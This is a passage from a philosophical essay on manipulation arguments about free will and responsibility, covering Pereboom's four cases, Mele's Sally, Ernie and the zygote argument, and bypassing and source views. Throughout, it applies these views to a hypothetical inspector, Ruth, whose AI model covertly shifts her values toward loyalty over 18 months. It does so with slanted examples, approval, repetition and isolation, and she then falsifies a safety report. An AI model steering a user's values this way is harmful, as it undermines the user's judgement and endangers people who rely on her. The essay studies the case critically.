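McKenna applies this advice to Pereboom's argument by starting with the last case, Case 4, where Plum is an ordinary man in a deterministic world. He adds details that Pereboom leaves out. Plum grew up and developed morally as other people do. He can feel guilt, resentment and gratitude, and he may feel terrible remorse about killing White. None of this proves that Plum is responsible, but it reminds us that we are judging a complete person, whereas Taylor described his wired-up man as a puppet.

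Someone who has not yet decided whether determinism rules out responsibility should then also leave open whether this Plum is responsible. The incompatibilist can't insist that Plum isn't responsible, because that is what the incompatibilist's argument is supposed to establish, and the compatibilist can't insist that he is.

McKenna then uses Pereboom's own claim that no difference between the cases matters. If it is an open question whether Plum is responsible in Case 4, it must also be open in Case 3, where his community trained him, in Case 2, where neuroscientists programmed him at the start of his life, and in Case 1, where they interfere with his thinking directly. Pereboom's argument needs the premise that Plum is not responsible in Case 1. McKenna thinks it is enough to cast real doubt on that premise, and he doesn't claim that Plum *is* responsible there.

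To make this easier to believe, McKenna borrows a point from Nomy Arpaly. Religious conversion, the birth of a child and hormonal changes can transform what people care about, sometimes without their having any say. If these people are still sane and rational afterwards, hardly anyone thinks they have stopped being responsible for what they do. If a new father falsifies his expense claims to pay for a nursery, the fact that he cared much less about money a year ago doesn't excuse him.

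McKenna's own example is a woman called Ann. When she was small, a parent died slowly while undergoing an early and brutal form of chemotherapy. She grew up believing that life is short and shouldn't be wasted. Ann regards this history as a source of her freedom, and it would be odd to tell her that she deserves no credit for how she lives.

Mele objects that when people remain responsible after changes like these, it is because they could freely accept or reject them. A convert can think about her new faith and give it up. If Mele is right, such cases give us no reason to hold Sally responsible, because she had no such opportunity. McKenna replies that some of these changes bypass the person's ability to accept or reject them, and that we often hold people responsible anyway. They disagree partly about how conversion and parenthood work, which thought experiments won't settle. Ruth's case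 falls between the two descriptions, because she had plenty of time to reject her new ranking but did not know where it was coming from.

In *The Zygote Argument remixed*, Fischer does something similar with Ernie. He starts with an Ernie whose parents conceived him when their contraception failed. A reader who meets this Ernie before hearing of the goddess Diana has little reason to think he has an excuse, and it is then hard to see why her planning would give him one.

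### Pereboom's reply and McKenna's rejoinder

According to McKenna, Pereboom answered the reversal in 2008 by distinguishing two ways of being undecided about whether Plum is responsible in Case 4. A confirmed agnostic thinks no further inquiry could settle the question, and she can consistently remain agnostic about every case back to Case 1. A neutral inquirer is still looking for considerations that would help her decide. Pereboom thinks the argument is for people like her, and that the manipulation cases provide those considerations. She finds it clear that Plum has an excuse when neuroscientists control him, sees that Case 4 is no different in any way that matters, and concludes that he has an excuse there too.

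McKenna agrees that a neutral inquirer is the right person to address, and he grants that Cases 1 and 2 should move her some way towards incompatibilism. But he thinks other considerations should move her back. One is how much Plum has in common with anyone she might meet, which should make her less sure of her first reaction to Case 1. Another is people like Ann. Pereboom himself accepts that his view conflicts with what most people would say about her, and that this counts against it.

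Suppose a neutral inquirer starts out 50 per cent confident that Plum is responsible in Case 4. Thinking about the neuroscientists brings her down to 30 per cent, and thinking about Ann brings her back up to 40. McKenna could accept these invented figures. Her confidence has fallen overall, so the manipulation cases have given her some reason, though not a decisive one, to be an incompatibilist.

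He adds that philosophers should not simply accept her final figure as the answer. People learned to use the concept of responsibility in ordinary life, where no team of neuroscientists produced anyone's decisions, so he thinks we should trust their judgements about familiar cases more than those about very strange ones. A philosopher should therefore give Ann's case more weight than the inquirer did.

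Whether this last point works depends on why ordinary judgements come so easily. Pereboom takes from Spinoza the idea that people think they are free because they don't know the causes of what they want. If so, our confidence about Ann may only show that we weren't thinking about causes, whereas the neuroscientists make the causes impossible to ignore. Pereboom has to assume that people excuse Plum in Case 1 because of something it shares with Case 4, not because it is so bizarre. McKenna has to assume that people would still hold Ann responsible if they fully understood that her upbringing determined what she did. Both also assume that the cases do not differ in any relevant way. Someone who rejects that premise can excuse Plum in Case 1 and blame him in Case 4 without siding with either Pereboom or McKenna.

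Even if McKenna has successfully defended compatibilism, he has not said whether we should blame Plum in Case 1. Most of us would think it unfair to blame someone when it is unclear whether he deserves it. McKenna is more confident about people whose lives are closer to ours, and thinks a compatibilist can safely say that Ernie acts freely and is responsible. Ruth's life is in some ways even closer to ours, since she lives in a world like ours and nobody planned her life. But unlike Ernie, she lost some of her values.

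### Softer versions of the hard line

Some philosophers accept that a manipulated person is responsible and then try to explain why we are so reluctant to blame her.

In a 2017 article on Ernie's case, Fischer suggested that we are really noticing a lack of autonomy, which responsibility does not require. Roughly, an autonomous person governs her life by her own values. A man who grew up in a strict sect and never questioned it may have little autonomy, but we can still blame him if he steals from another member. Fischer could say that the assistant took away some of Ruth's autonomy but left her responsible for the report. This would explain why she has a complaint against whoever shaped her. It fits Sally less well, because people who hear about her feel that she has lost something but also think it would be unfair to blame her for killing George. Fischer has to say that they are mistaken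 about what they are reacting to.

In 2004 McKenna proposed that a person manipulated in mid-life is just as responsible for what she does afterwards as someone who wasn't manipulated, but is responsible for fewer things. Sally would be responsible for the killing but not for her character, while Chuck would be responsible for both. Ruth would be fully to blame for the report, but not for the ranking that led her to falsify it. An inspector who had deliberately talked himself into putting his friends first would be to blame for both. De Marco and Cyr observe that this reply may amount to denying the no-difference premise, depending on how one states that premise. The reply is also little comfort to Ruth, who wants to know how much blame she deserves for the report.

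Cyr answers that manipulation of this kind can reduce blame for the act itself. He thinks compatibilists have to say this about certain mid-life cases, and he compares the responsibility of someone like Sally with a young child's. He is still an internalist, because he does not think her history itself makes the difference. Patrick Todd has argued that even reduced blame is enough to refute compatibilism. McKenna is willing to concede the reduction but denies that it refutes compatibilism.

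### How much less blame?

Montminy and Tinney (2018), in *Manipulation and Degrees of Blameworthiness*, also argue that a manipulated person is blameworthy, but less so than someone who wasn't manipulated. Their reason is that it is harder for her to do the right thing, which they explain in terms of Fischer and Ravizza's responsiveness to reasons. Plum in Case 1 has an opportunity to kill for his own advantage in many "nearby worlds" (slightly different ways things could have gone), but he refrains in relatively few of them.

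Suppose Ruth would refrain in 5 of 100 nearby situations in which she could falsify a report to protect a colleague. Tom, an inspector who has never used the assistant, would refrain in 40. This time both sign a false report. If these figures measure difficulty, refusing was much harder for Ruth than for Tom, so she deserves less blame than he does, but still some.

The figures depend heavily on which situations we count. Suppose we add another 100 in which the false report could get someone killed, and that Ruth would refrain in 60 of these and Tom in 70. Ruth now refrains in 65 of the 200 situations (32.5 per cent) and Tom in 110 (55 per cent). Tom was eight times as likely as Ruth to refrain, and now he is less than twice as likely, although neither of them has changed. We also have to decide whether the assistant's influence stays the same in every situation. If we include situations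 in which it never slanted its examples, Ruth will refrain far more often.

Even if everyone agreed on the figures, we could not work out from them how much to reduce Ruth's blame. It doesn't follow from 5 and 40 that she deserves one eighth of the blame Tom deserves, or even half.

Coates and Swenson, who also build on Fischer and Ravizza, consider the situations in which the person would respond to reasons and how similar they are to the actual one. On their view, the more similar they are, the more control she had and the more responsible she is. This can give a different result from counting the situations. Ruth's 5 situations might differ from the actual one only in that the valve looked slightly worn, while in all of Tom's 40 a regulator was about to arrive. Ruth would then be more responsible than Tom, even though she would refrain in far fewer situations.

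A more serious problem is that someone who rarely refrains from doing wrong may simply not want to refrain. A hired killer who would turn down 5 jobs in 100 seems no less guilty of his murders than one who would turn down 40. If anything, he seems worse. Sally did not struggle to spare George, because she saw no good reason to spare him. If rarely refraining is enough to reduce blame, it should reduce Chuck's blame as much as hers. Montminy and Tinney could avoid this by saying that difficulty reduces blame only when the person is not responsible for the difficulty. But then a judge would have to look beyond the person's state of mind when she acted and find out how she came to have the difficulty.

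### Where the hard line fits Ruth

The hard line is easiest to accept for Ruth if her new ranking has become a settled part of how she lives. Suppose she has put loyalty first for several years, can explain why, and has kept her view through arguments with people who disagree. She knows that others rely on her reports, and she would still refuse to hide a dangerous fault. She is then much like a convert who has grown into her faith, and it would be strange to keep excusing everything she does out of loyalty because of conversations from years ago. The hard line is even more plausible in the open-argument variant, where she could see what the assistant was trying to do.

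It is much less plausible if she signs the report a week after her ranking has shifted, before she has had to defend it to anyone or seen what it leads to. Her endorsement may then be little more than agreement with what the assistant encouraged her to think. The same is true if the conversations have made her stop noticing the people who depend on the valve, because she may then fail the test of responsiveness as well. And if they had replaced most of what she cared about, as the psychologists did to Sally, an internalist would have to blame her for acting on values she never had a chance to refuse.

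## Judging by how the values were acquired

If Sally has an excuse, it is presumably that she never had a chance to refuse the values she acted on. Externalists (also called historicists) think such facts about a person's past can affect what she deserves. On their view, two people can be in the same state of mind and do the same thing, yet only one of them may be responsible for it.

In *Nonconsensual neurocorrectives, bypassing, and free action*, De Marco (2021) uses Mele's example of two fathers. Pat was a mediocre father who felt guilty about it and spent years working to become a good one. Paul was also a mediocre father, but he was content with his selfish values until scientists gave him Pat's values overnight and erased the ones that competed with them. Each man now takes out a large loan to pay for his daughter's first year at an expensive college. Both reason well and stand by their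 decision, and neither could bring himself to do otherwise. Yet Pat seems to decide freely and Paul doesn't. Sympathy for Paul and a wish to spare him blame can't explain this difference, because he has done nothing wrong.

Many externalists explain the difference in terms of bypassing. People can critically assess their values, endorse them, and keep or revise them. Pat used these capacities for years, whereas the scientists bypassed Paul's when they changed him.

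### Why bypassing alone does not excuse

On the simplest view of this kind, nobody acts freely on an attitude acquired through bypassing, unless he arranged the bypassing or consented to it. De Marco points out that critics sometimes attribute this view to externalists, but that externalists reject it because it would excuse too much. McKenna notes that bad digestion or a spike in blood sugar can affect a decision without affecting anyone's freedom. If a manager turns down a request for leave because he has indigestion, we still blame him.

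So the change also has to be large enough, and philosophers measure its size in different ways. They may consider how many attitudes changed, how central these were to the person, or how easily she could resist the new attitudes or get rid of them. Ruth's change was small by the first measure, since only one ranking shifted, but honesty had been central to how she lived.

A change can bypass someone's capacities without anyone intending it. De Marco imagines a drug that makes offenders more empathetic and, as a side effect, gives one of them a taste for comedies. The drug bypasses her capacities in producing the taste just as it does in producing the empathy. Anyone who judges only by bypassing must therefore reach the same verdict on Ruth whether the operator wanted her to put loyalty first, as in variant (a), or nobody did, as in variant (b).

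### Three conditions

Mele's condition has four parts, and Sally meets all of them. For years, her values ruled out even a desire to kill anyone. She was responsible for having those values. Then very recent manipulation that she neither consented to nor was responsible for suddenly and radically transformed them, making killing George attractive to her. Finally, the transformation left her unable to bring herself to spare him, or able to do so only because of other implanted values radically unlike those she lost. Mele means the kind of inability Martin Luther supposedly expressed when he said he could do no other. Luther's reasoning was in good order, but he saw so clearly what he had to do that nothing else was an option.

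Ruth's change was too gradual to meet the third part, and she probably doesn't meet the last part either. If she could still have brought herself to write an honest report, it would have been partly because she still valued honesty, a value that long predates the assistant.

McKenna recommends the hard line, but he has also developed a modest historical view. It concerns values that a person cannot shed, meaning that she can neither get rid of them nor weaken them before she has to act. As De Marco explains it, such a value can take away her freedom if she acquired it through bypassing and never had the opportunity to assess, endorse and sustain it using her own abilities. Whether she can shed a value depends on how long she has. Ruth might be unable to shed her ranking between lunch and a five o'clock deadline, but able to do so over a month of thought.

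Fischer and Ravizza require that the process behind a decision be the person's own, which she makes it by taking responsibility for it. As Mele sets it out, she must see that her choices have effects in the world, see herself as a fair target for other people's resentment, gratitude and similar attitudes, and base both beliefs on her evidence in an appropriate way. Children typically learn this when others thank them or tell them off. A person takes responsibility for a kind of process, so she needn't do it again for every decision. Fischer thinks bypassing threatens her freedom when it changes the process so much that it is no longer of a kind she has taken responsibility for.

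But it is unclear what counts as the same kind of process. If a judge describes Ruth's process as thinking over her reasons, Ruth took responsibility for it decades ago. If the judge describes it as thinking over her reasons with a ranking that the assistant had encouraged, Ruth may never have taken responsibility for it. Both descriptions are accurate, so the judge would have to choose one before applying the condition to Ruth.

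### People without a past

Fischer and Ravizza require the right kind of history for responsibility, while Mele requires only that the person lack a certain bad kind. Philosophers have tried to decide between these requirements by imagining agents with no history. Mele's Athena comes into existence by magic with a full set of beliefs, desires and values, and she can drop any of her values at will. If she is possible, she seems able to be responsible for the first thing she does, in which case responsibility does not require a history.

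Mele has never claimed that she is possible. On Donald Davidson's theory of the mind, a being who came about in this way would not yet have any thoughts. Mele therefore adds beings he calls minutelings. Technicians grow cloned bodies that stay unconscious for years, then give each one a psychological profile copied from a real person, after which it can live for at most a minute. If a minuteling spends that minute making a morally important decision, Mele doesn't know whether it is responsible, and he doesn't need to know, because nobody has taken any earlier values from it. McKenna's condition is harder to apply, because a minuteling has had no opportunity to assess its values but also had no capacities for anyone to bypass.

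Mele also doubts that a person's view of herself must have the right history. In his example, Phil believes, on philosophical grounds, that nobody is a fair target for resentment or gratitude. One night surgeons secretly give him the opposite belief. The next morning he helps build a house for charity, as he often does at weekends, and thinks for once that he deserves some credit. It would be odd to deny him it because of where his belief came from. Mele concludes that externalists are safest if they require only the absence of a bad history. For Ruth, this would mean looking for something that went wrong in those 18 months, without first having to prove that she had built her character properly.

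### Childhood and indoctrination

Children get their first values before they can assess any values, yet most grow into responsible people. Cyr, in *Why History Matters for Moral Responsibility*, uses this against externalists. If a child can be responsible for acting on values she never controlled, he sees no reason why Beth, whose values were secretly changed, can't be.

Mele answers with Mickey, a very nice little boy who is just about old enough to be responsible for his actions. Manipulators give him a little rascal's values overnight, and the next morning he gleefully does something unkind. It seems unfair to blame him. He wasn't responsible for his old values, but he had some control over them because he had learned from the consequences of his actions. Without the manipulation, he would also have been very unlikely to do anything nasty. Cyr replies that control too weak to make a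 child responsible for his values can't make the difference to whether he is to blame. He compares little Tony, who grew into his values in the ordinary way, with little Anton, who received the same values last night, and thinks both are responsible.

Mele's four-part condition doesn't settle this, because small children have no long-standing values for anyone to overturn. Mele relies instead on his judgement about Mickey. McKenna has suggested that, for children, only the content of their first values may matter. Some values could be so objectionable that they prevent a child from becoming a moral agent, however the child got them.

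Ishtiyaque Haji and Stefaan Cuypers distinguish an initial, childhood stage of moral agency from a later one. Since no child chooses her first values, they ask whether the way she acquired them allows her to become someone who can be responsible for acting on them. They use this test to separate moral education from indoctrination. Suppose two mothers teach their three-year-old sons never to lie. One answers her son's questions about white lies, while the other locks her son in his room whenever he asks. Neither boy could assess the rule when he first learned it, but only the first is learning how to assess it later. In the later stage, a person already has values of her own and is supposed to use them to assess any changes. In Haji's own view, responsibility does not require a past, but anyone who has one must have a past of a certain sort to be responsible.

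Ruth is an adult, but the contrast between the mothers applies to her too. Whether the assistant made it easier or harder for her to question what it encouraged may matter more than whether she chose to start valuing loyalty.

### When values disappear

De Marco (2019) notes in *Brain Interventions, Moral Responsibility, and Control over One's Mental Life* that manipulators in the usual stories implant new values and also delete the old ones that compete with them. Manipulators could make either change without the other. Suppose the psychologists implant nothing in Sally and only erase her kindness. She has always disliked George, and now nothing holds her back, so she kills him.

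She acted on an old dislike that nobody gave her. A condition that covers only attitudes acquired through bypassing therefore can't excuse her, although she seems to have nearly as good an excuse as before. De Marco and Cyr describe bypassing views more broadly, as concerning attitudes that bypassing has changed, but her dislike hasn't changed either. An externalist should also consider the values that would have stopped her. This fits the idea behind bypassing, since the bypassed capacities include the capacity to keep the values one already has.

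Deletion may also be harder to notice. The original Sally woke up surprised by a desire to kill, but someone who has stopped caring about something has no new desire to be surprised by. Ruth may value loyalty no more than she did two years ago but care less about honesty. If so, someone who asks only where her loyalty came from will miss the change.

### Ernie again

No condition based on bypassing can excuse Ernie, so an externalist may take the hard line on him and the soft line on Sally. De Marco and Cyr note that defenders of soft-line views often explicitly combine the two replies.

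The combination isn't arbitrary, since only Sally lost values she had made her own. But anyone still convinced that Ernie has an excuse needs another explanation for it. A manipulator-focused view can provide one, though it has trouble accounting for the woman whom a freak storm changed. Ruth was an adult with settled values when she started using the assistant, so a bypassing view could be right about her even if it is wrong about Ernie.

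### Growing into new values

Externalists don't think Paul's lack of freedom as a father has to be permanent. De Marco adapts a story of Mele's to explain how Paul might regain that freedom. Paul has always valued his own happiness above everything else, and the scientists left this value alone. Over the following year, he learns that nothing makes him happier than his children's welfare. He can now embrace his new values because of a value he already had.

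Cyr asks why this couldn't happen on the first morning, since Paul thought his new values over and approved of them before he took out the loan. De Marco agrees that this is a problem. He says that Paul's approval didn't count for much because other implanted values guided it, but that no defender of a bypassing view has fully explained how people recover from changes this thorough. Cyr avoids the problem because he thinks manipulation only reduces responsibility. He can say that Paul has a little responsibility straight away and gains more as he reflects on and shapes his values.

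A narrower change is easier to assess. Manipulators give Judith a strong desire to punch her friend Jane but leave her other values alone. De Marco suggests that if Judith considers the desire and has no wish to change it, she can be free when she acts on it. If she would rather be rid of it, she isn't free until she has had a chance to weaken it, remove it or learn to resist it reliably.

Ruth is more like Judith than like Paul, because she has held most of her values for a long time. She also endorsed her ranking on reflection, which counts against excusing her. But her endorsement would count for less if she did all her reflecting in conversation with the assistant.

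### Changing someone's values by talking to her

*The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology* quotes a distinction drawn by Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel, who call an influence indirect if it reaches the mind through the senses and direct if it reaches the brain in some other way. Conversation is always indirect, so the assistant's influence on Ruth was too. People usually assume they have the most control over influences they consciously perceive, because they can think about them.

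*The Mystery of Mental Integrity* compares three ways of making someone believe that the Earth is flat. In the first, a speaker tries to persuade her, and she can consider who is speaking and what would follow if the claim were true. In the second, she hears the same words because a device stimulates her auditory cortex. In the third, a device makes her believe the claim without assessing it. Only the third way bypasses her control. The paper compares this control to quality control, in which she checks whether something new roughly fits what she already believes, wants and values.

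So whether an influence is direct doesn't settle whether it bypasses a person's judgement. In Mele's story about Carl's snacks, the manipulator influences Carl indirectly, by flashing a subliminal message that gives him an urge to eat. The message reaches Carl through his eyes, but he has no chance to check it. Ruth only had conversations with the assistant, but it may still have bypassed her judgement, depending on how those conversations worked.

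Open argument doesn't count as bypassing under any of these conditions. De Marco imagines a teaching method that reforms offenders more thoroughly than anyone thought possible, while fully engaging their capacity to control their own minds. It might change them as much as a drug would, but on a bypassing view they have no excuse. Neither does Ruth in the open-argument variant. An exception might be a case where an assistant gave her 200 arguments the night before she signed. Fischer asks whether the person had a "reasonable and fair opportunity" to filter a new attitude through her character and reasoning, and one night would hardly be enough.

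Selected evidence is a harder case. Ruth could think about every example the assistant gave her, but not the ones it left out. A juror who hears only the prosecution's witnesses may reason perfectly well and still reach an unfair verdict. Fischer could say that Ruth had no fair opportunity to assess loyalty if she had no reason to suspect the slant. McKenna's condition helps her less, because she was able to look for other examples and had 18 months to do it, and Mele's doesn't help her at all. Her best excuse may be ignorance. If the examples convinced her that covering for colleagues nearly always turns out well, she signed partly because of a false belief about the likely consequences.

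Approval and repetition come closest to bypassing. A warm reply is not a reason to think that loyalty matters more than honesty. Whether such replies made Ruth fonder of loyalty is an empirical question, but if they did, part of the change happened without her judging anything. But valuing something also involves believing it is good, so at some point she had to come to think her new ranking was right. If she thought the ranking over on a long walk and her older values supported it, she is like Judith after Judith has considered her desire and decided to keep it.

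Repetition can interfere with this process. De Marco notes that the state might give an offender a drug periodically, and that each new dose could undo his efforts to resist it. Similarly, Ruth might begin to doubt her ranking on Sunday and lose the doubt during Monday's conversation. She would then have had many opportunities to revise the ranking, but none that lasted long enough. Fischer could deny that these were fair opportunities. McKenna could perhaps excuse her too, if the daily conversations made the ranking impossible to shed before she signed.

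Isolation from other views doesn't give a person new values, but it removes the people who would challenge the ones she has. A condition that concerns only how she acquired her values doesn't cover this. McKenna's and Fischer's conditions can, because she may no longer have a real opportunity to assess what she believes. How she became isolated also matters. A woman who chooses to live alone on an island has less reason to complain than one whose assistant kept discouraging her from confiding in her sister. Ruth still saw her colleagues every day, so isolation gives her an excuse only if she had stopped talking to other people about such things.

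In the covert variants, the assistant combined slanted examples with approval. Mele's condition doesn't excuse Ruth, and McKenna's probably doesn't either, unless repetition kept her from shedding the ranking. Fischer's might, if the conversations left her no fair chance to see what was happening. De Marco adds that a change too small to take away someone's freedom may still reduce it. This fits Ruth's case better than a complete excuse does, since she could have questioned her ranking but had less reason to than an open argument would have given her.

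### Legitimate changes

Some writers on AI ask instead whether a change of values was legitimate, and judge this by how far the person determined it herself. On this criterion, the slanted examples count against the assistant even if they went through Ruth's reasoning, because the assistant steered that reasoning without telling her. The criterion also applies when nobody's values change. Suppose a user is beginning to lose interest in money, and his assistant keeps drawing his attention back to his savings. It hasn't given him a new value, so a bypassing view has nothing to assess, but it may have prevented a legitimate change.

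A strict version would rule out too many ordinary changes of character. Cyr discusses Marcela Herdova's argument that people rarely choose major changes of character rationally, because they can't appreciate the reasons for the new values until they have them. If so, few religious converts or new parents fully determine what they come to care about. Herdova thinks such changes threaten responsibility just as manipulation does. Cyr agrees that the cases are alike but concludes only that responsibility is reduced. On this view, a cruel man who suddenly finds faith and then does something kind deserves some credit for it, though less than someone who worked at becoming kind.

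The criterion seems better suited to judging the assistant than to judging Ruth. People who design such systems can use it to decide which influences to avoid. If a change was illegitimate, Ruth has probably been wronged, but it doesn't follow that she has an excuse for the report.

### Many small steps

Nothing the assistant wrote on any one day would have excused Ruth. Suppose we could measure how strongly she favours loyalty over honesty on a scale from 0 to 100, and each daily conversation moved her by a tenth of a point. An ordinary event, such as a bad lunch, might move her further. But if 540 of these daily changes went up or down at random, she would typically end up about 2 points from where she started, whereas if they all went towards loyalty, she would end up 54 points away.

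Small influences can add up to a large change if they all push the same way. If each of them bypassed Ruth's judgement, so did the whole change, and the small size of each step is no reason to deny her any excuse. If she properly assessed what she read each day, the change is more like the result of a long education. She might also have assessed each conversation without noticing their combined effect, in which case she never assessed the overall change.

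This last possibility gives her some excuse, but many people could claim the same. A young lawyer may join a firm intending to be scrupulous and, after 18 months of lunches with the partners, think that padding a bill is normal. We still blame him when he pads one. Ruth can point out that he knew what sort of people the partners were, while she had no idea that the assistant favoured anything. Her excuse is weaker if she had some reason to reread her old conversations and a few of them would have made the pattern obvious.

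Cyr raises a related difficulty for Mele, who holds Carl responsible for eating the snacks. The subliminal message only gave Carl an urge of a kind he usually resists. Cyr imagines a series of cases between this one and a case in which Carl is manipulated as thoroughly as Beth. Mele seems to need a point in the series at which full responsibility suddenly turns into none. On Cyr's view, responsibility falls gradually, and manipulation alone never reduces it to zero. Cyr admits that Mele could also allow for degrees of responsibility, and De Marco's remarks about partial freedom suggest how. So the lack of a sharp boundary doesn't refute bypassing views, but it is a reason to be suspicious of any verdict that Ruth is wholly guilty or wholly innocent.

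### Coming back every day

Nobody forced Ruth to keep using the assistant. Even if she has an excuse for signing the report, she might still be derivatively responsible for it because of her earlier decisions to return to the assistant. The drunk driver is responsible in this way for killing the pedestrian, but he knew what drink does to people. Ruth thought she was talking about her work, and starting those conversations is not enough to make her responsible for a change in her values that she had no reason to expect.

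Suppose her sister had told her after six months, "You used to report people for this, and now you make excuses for them," and Ruth had looked back through the conversations, seen that the assistant always favored loyalty, and carried on because she enjoyed its company. She would then be more responsible, because she would have known roughly what she was risking. She would be even more responsible if she had chosen this assistant in the hope that it would cure her of her scruples, which would make her rather like Chuck.

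Most real users would probably fall between these cases. Ruth may have seen a general warning that assistants tend to flatter people and ignored it. That would make her careless, but carelessness about flattery is a lesser fault than deliberately falsifying a report, so it shouldn't automatically make her fully to blame for the report. Accepting an operator's terms of use also doesn't amount to consenting to a change of values, and consent would matter only if she understood what she was agreeing to.

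### What to find out

Someone who wants to judge Ruth by how she acquired her ranking would need to establish:

- how she weighed loyalty against honesty before she used the assistant, and whether she came to care more about loyalty or less about honesty;
- how much of the change came from arguments, selected examples, approval and repetition, or a lack of other views;
- whether she knew that the assistant favoured loyalty, or could easily have found out;
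- whether she thought about her ranking away from the assistant, and which of her older values supported it;
- how long she had held it when she signed the report, and whether she could have resisted or dropped it by then;
- who else she talked to about such questions during the 18 months, and why she stopped if she did;
- what warnings she had, and what she did about them.

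## Judging by who did the shaping, and with what intention

A judge could establish all of these facts about Ruth and still not know whether anybody wanted her to change. This may matter a great deal on manipulator-focused views, which hold that being subject to another agent's will can reduce or remove a person's responsibility, even if her own judgement was working normally. On these views, Ernie might have an excuse because he carried out Diana's plan, an explanation unavailable to any bypassing view. His double, whom De Marco and Cyr call Bernie, did the same thing for the same reasons, but nobody had planned it.

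Unlike a puppet, Ernie thinks, and he made his own decisions for thirty years. Calling him Diana's puppet is natural, but anyone who wants to excuse him because of her has to say more exactly what her plan took away from him.

### Fewer possible lives

Yaffe compares two people who grow up confined to a dark room. One has a jailer, who wants to make him too docile to rebel against the monarch. The other suffers the same confinement through misfortune and becomes just as docile. If the prisoner started to grow rebellious, the jailer would intervene, but nobody would stop the unlucky man from becoming rebellious. Yaffe concludes that the jailer limits his prisoner's freedom in a way that misfortune does not, because the prisoner has fewer possible lives open to him.

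The jailer has to be able to enforce those limits. In a variation of the story, the monarch is desperate to prevent a rescue but can't control his own servants. Yaffe thinks this monarch doesn't take away the prisoner's freedom.

De Marco and Cyr point out that Black also left Jones fewer possible lives, since he would have stepped in if Jones had decided not to shoot. Yet Jones seems responsible. Yaffe can avoid excusing him by requiring that the manipulator has actually done something to the person. Yaffe's account faces a harder problem if it requires the manipulator to keep watching. If the psychologists had died the moment they finished with Sally, she would seem no more to blame for killing George. Yaffe could answer that a manipulator as powerful as Diana does all her correcting in advance, when she chooses among possible zygotes. Marius Usher's own view relies on manipulators who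 stay ready to intervene, and he accepts that this view does not excuse Ernie.

Robyn Repko Waller holds that a person deserves less blame for an act than she otherwise would if someone else effectively intended her to do it and intervened to bring it about, unless she deliberately got them to intend it. This covers both Ernie and Sally, whether or not the manipulator is still alive. It also covers ordinary suggestions. If a friend tells Carl to have a chocolate bar because he has been irritable, and he has one, he deserves less blame for eating it. Waller can say that the reduction is tiny, but her conditions don't explain why it should be tiny for Carl and large for Ernie.

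Eric Christian Barnes thinks full freedom requires a kind of creativity. The person must act, in at least one nearby possible situation, in a way that nobody in her community has communicated to her. Barnes counts Diana as part of Ernie's community because she directly shaped his development. De Marco and Cyr grant this for the sake of argument, though they can't see how someone communicates an idea by altering a zygote.

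Herdova says that Ernie is Diana's tool and lists typical signs of being one. For instance, Diana covertly ensured what he would do, had an interest in his doing it, and could have made him do something else. The more of these signs there are, the more one person is another's tool. Ernie shows all of them, and so does Sally when she kills George.

### Why Diana might be the source of Ernie's act

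In 2017 Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias gave the most detailed account of what a manipulator takes away. They argue that Ernie is one of the causes of what he does, but not its causal source. Their account relies on interventionism, a theory of causation that develops the commonsense idea that if A causes B, someone could in principle use A to manipulate B (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causation and Manipulability*).

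To test whether A causes B, we imagine changing A directly while leaving its usual causes and the background conditions alone. If B would then change too, A is a cause of B. Turning up a thermostat warms the room, so the thermostat's setting is a cause of the room's temperature. The position of a barometer's needle doesn't cause storms, because forcing the needle to "storm" doesn't change the weather.

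In *Desperately Seeking Sourcehood*, Tierney and Glick describe how Deery and Nahmias apply this to a version of Ernie's story. Diana wants him to find a wallet in thirty years and keep the $500 inside. She makes his zygote so that this will happen, and he keeps the money. If he had decided to return the wallet, he would have returned it, so his decision was a cause of what he did. Diana's decision was also a cause, since she would have made a different zygote if she had wanted something else.

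Deery and Nahmias say that the source of an event is whichever cause has the strongest connection with it. They compare connections in two respects, which Tierney and Glick call reliability and stability. A connection is more reliable if we can predict the effect from a wider range of changes to the cause, with the background held fixed. In De Marco and Cyr's example, a world-class darts player hits whichever part of the board she decides to aim at, whereas we can predict much less about where an ordinary player's dart will land from his decision. A connection is more stable if it survives more changes in the background. A shot to the heart and a shot to the leg may both kill a man if no doctor is near, but death from the leg wound depends much more on the doctor's absence.

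The difference in stability is easiest to see if something unexpected happens after Ernie decides to keep the money. In Deery and Nahmias's example, his sister texts him that she has landed on Mars, and he is so proud of her that he forgets about the wallet and walks off. If that text had arrived, Ernie's decision would not have led to the theft, but Diana's still would have, because she would have foreseen the text and made a slightly different zygote.

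Suppose we check 100 ways the circumstances might have differed. Ernie's decision leads to the theft in 90 of them, and Diana's in all 100. Bernie's world is also deterministic, but no earlier event is as strongly connected with his theft as Diana's decision is with Ernie's. His parents' decision to have a child might lead to his theft in only one of the 100 cases, since almost any change over thirty years would have sent him down another street. Bernie's own decision leads to the theft in 90 cases, so it has the strongest connection with the theft, and he is its source.

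These invented figures also show how the account answers the no-difference premise. If determinism is true, the complete state of the world before Bernie's birth guaranteed that he would take the money. But a single event from that time might not have led him to take it if other things had been different. Diana's decision still would have, because she would have adjusted her plan.

Deery and Nahmias do not say whether Ernie lacks responsibility altogether or only has less of it. They also allow that he and Diana could share responsibility equally if their decisions were equally strong causes.

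But Ernie's decision scores 90 whether or not Diana exists. Tierney and Glick say that his decision is as strongly connected to his act as Bernie's is to his. Ernie therefore has as much control over his act as Bernie has over his own, and the only difference is that someone else has more control over Ernie's act than he does. Perhaps being the source of something is a matter of comparison, like being the tallest person in a room. We would then need a reason to think that what Ernie deserves depends on the comparison rather than just on how much control he has.

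Tierney and Glick have a more technical objection. Suppose a mafia boss hires an assassin, who decides to poison the victim's dinner on a Thursday. The assassin's decision is the more reliable cause, but the boss's is the more stable one. The assassin's is more reliable because he chooses the method and the day, while the boss only chooses whether to hire someone and whom. Deery and Nahmias count a connection as stronger only if it is both more reliable and more stable, so on their definition neither decision is a stronger cause than the other.

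They could give one of the two more weight. Tierney and Glick argue that any way of doing this either leads to implausible judgements about who is responsible or undermines the reply to the manipulation argument. De Marco and Cyr point out that the problem could affect even Sally's case. If the psychologists only wanted her to kill her neighbour and left her to decide how and when, they are like the boss and she is like the assassin.

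### The storm

De Marco and Cyr give the name Natalie to the woman whose values a freak storm changed. Nobody intended the change or the killing that followed, so Waller, Barnes and Herdova have no grounds for excusing her. Yaffe has none either, because nothing would have pushed her back toward her new values if she had begun to recover her old ones. The storm isn't the source of the killing in Deery and Nahmias's sense, because the connection between the two is too fragile, since Natalie would still be kind if the lightning had struck a street away.

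Many people who hold these views readily say that Natalie is responsible. This is hard to accept if they also excuse Sally. The two women lost the same values, with equally little warning, and now think the same way. If Sally deserves less blame because psychologists changed her values, Natalie could reasonably ask why she deserves more just because she was unlucky.

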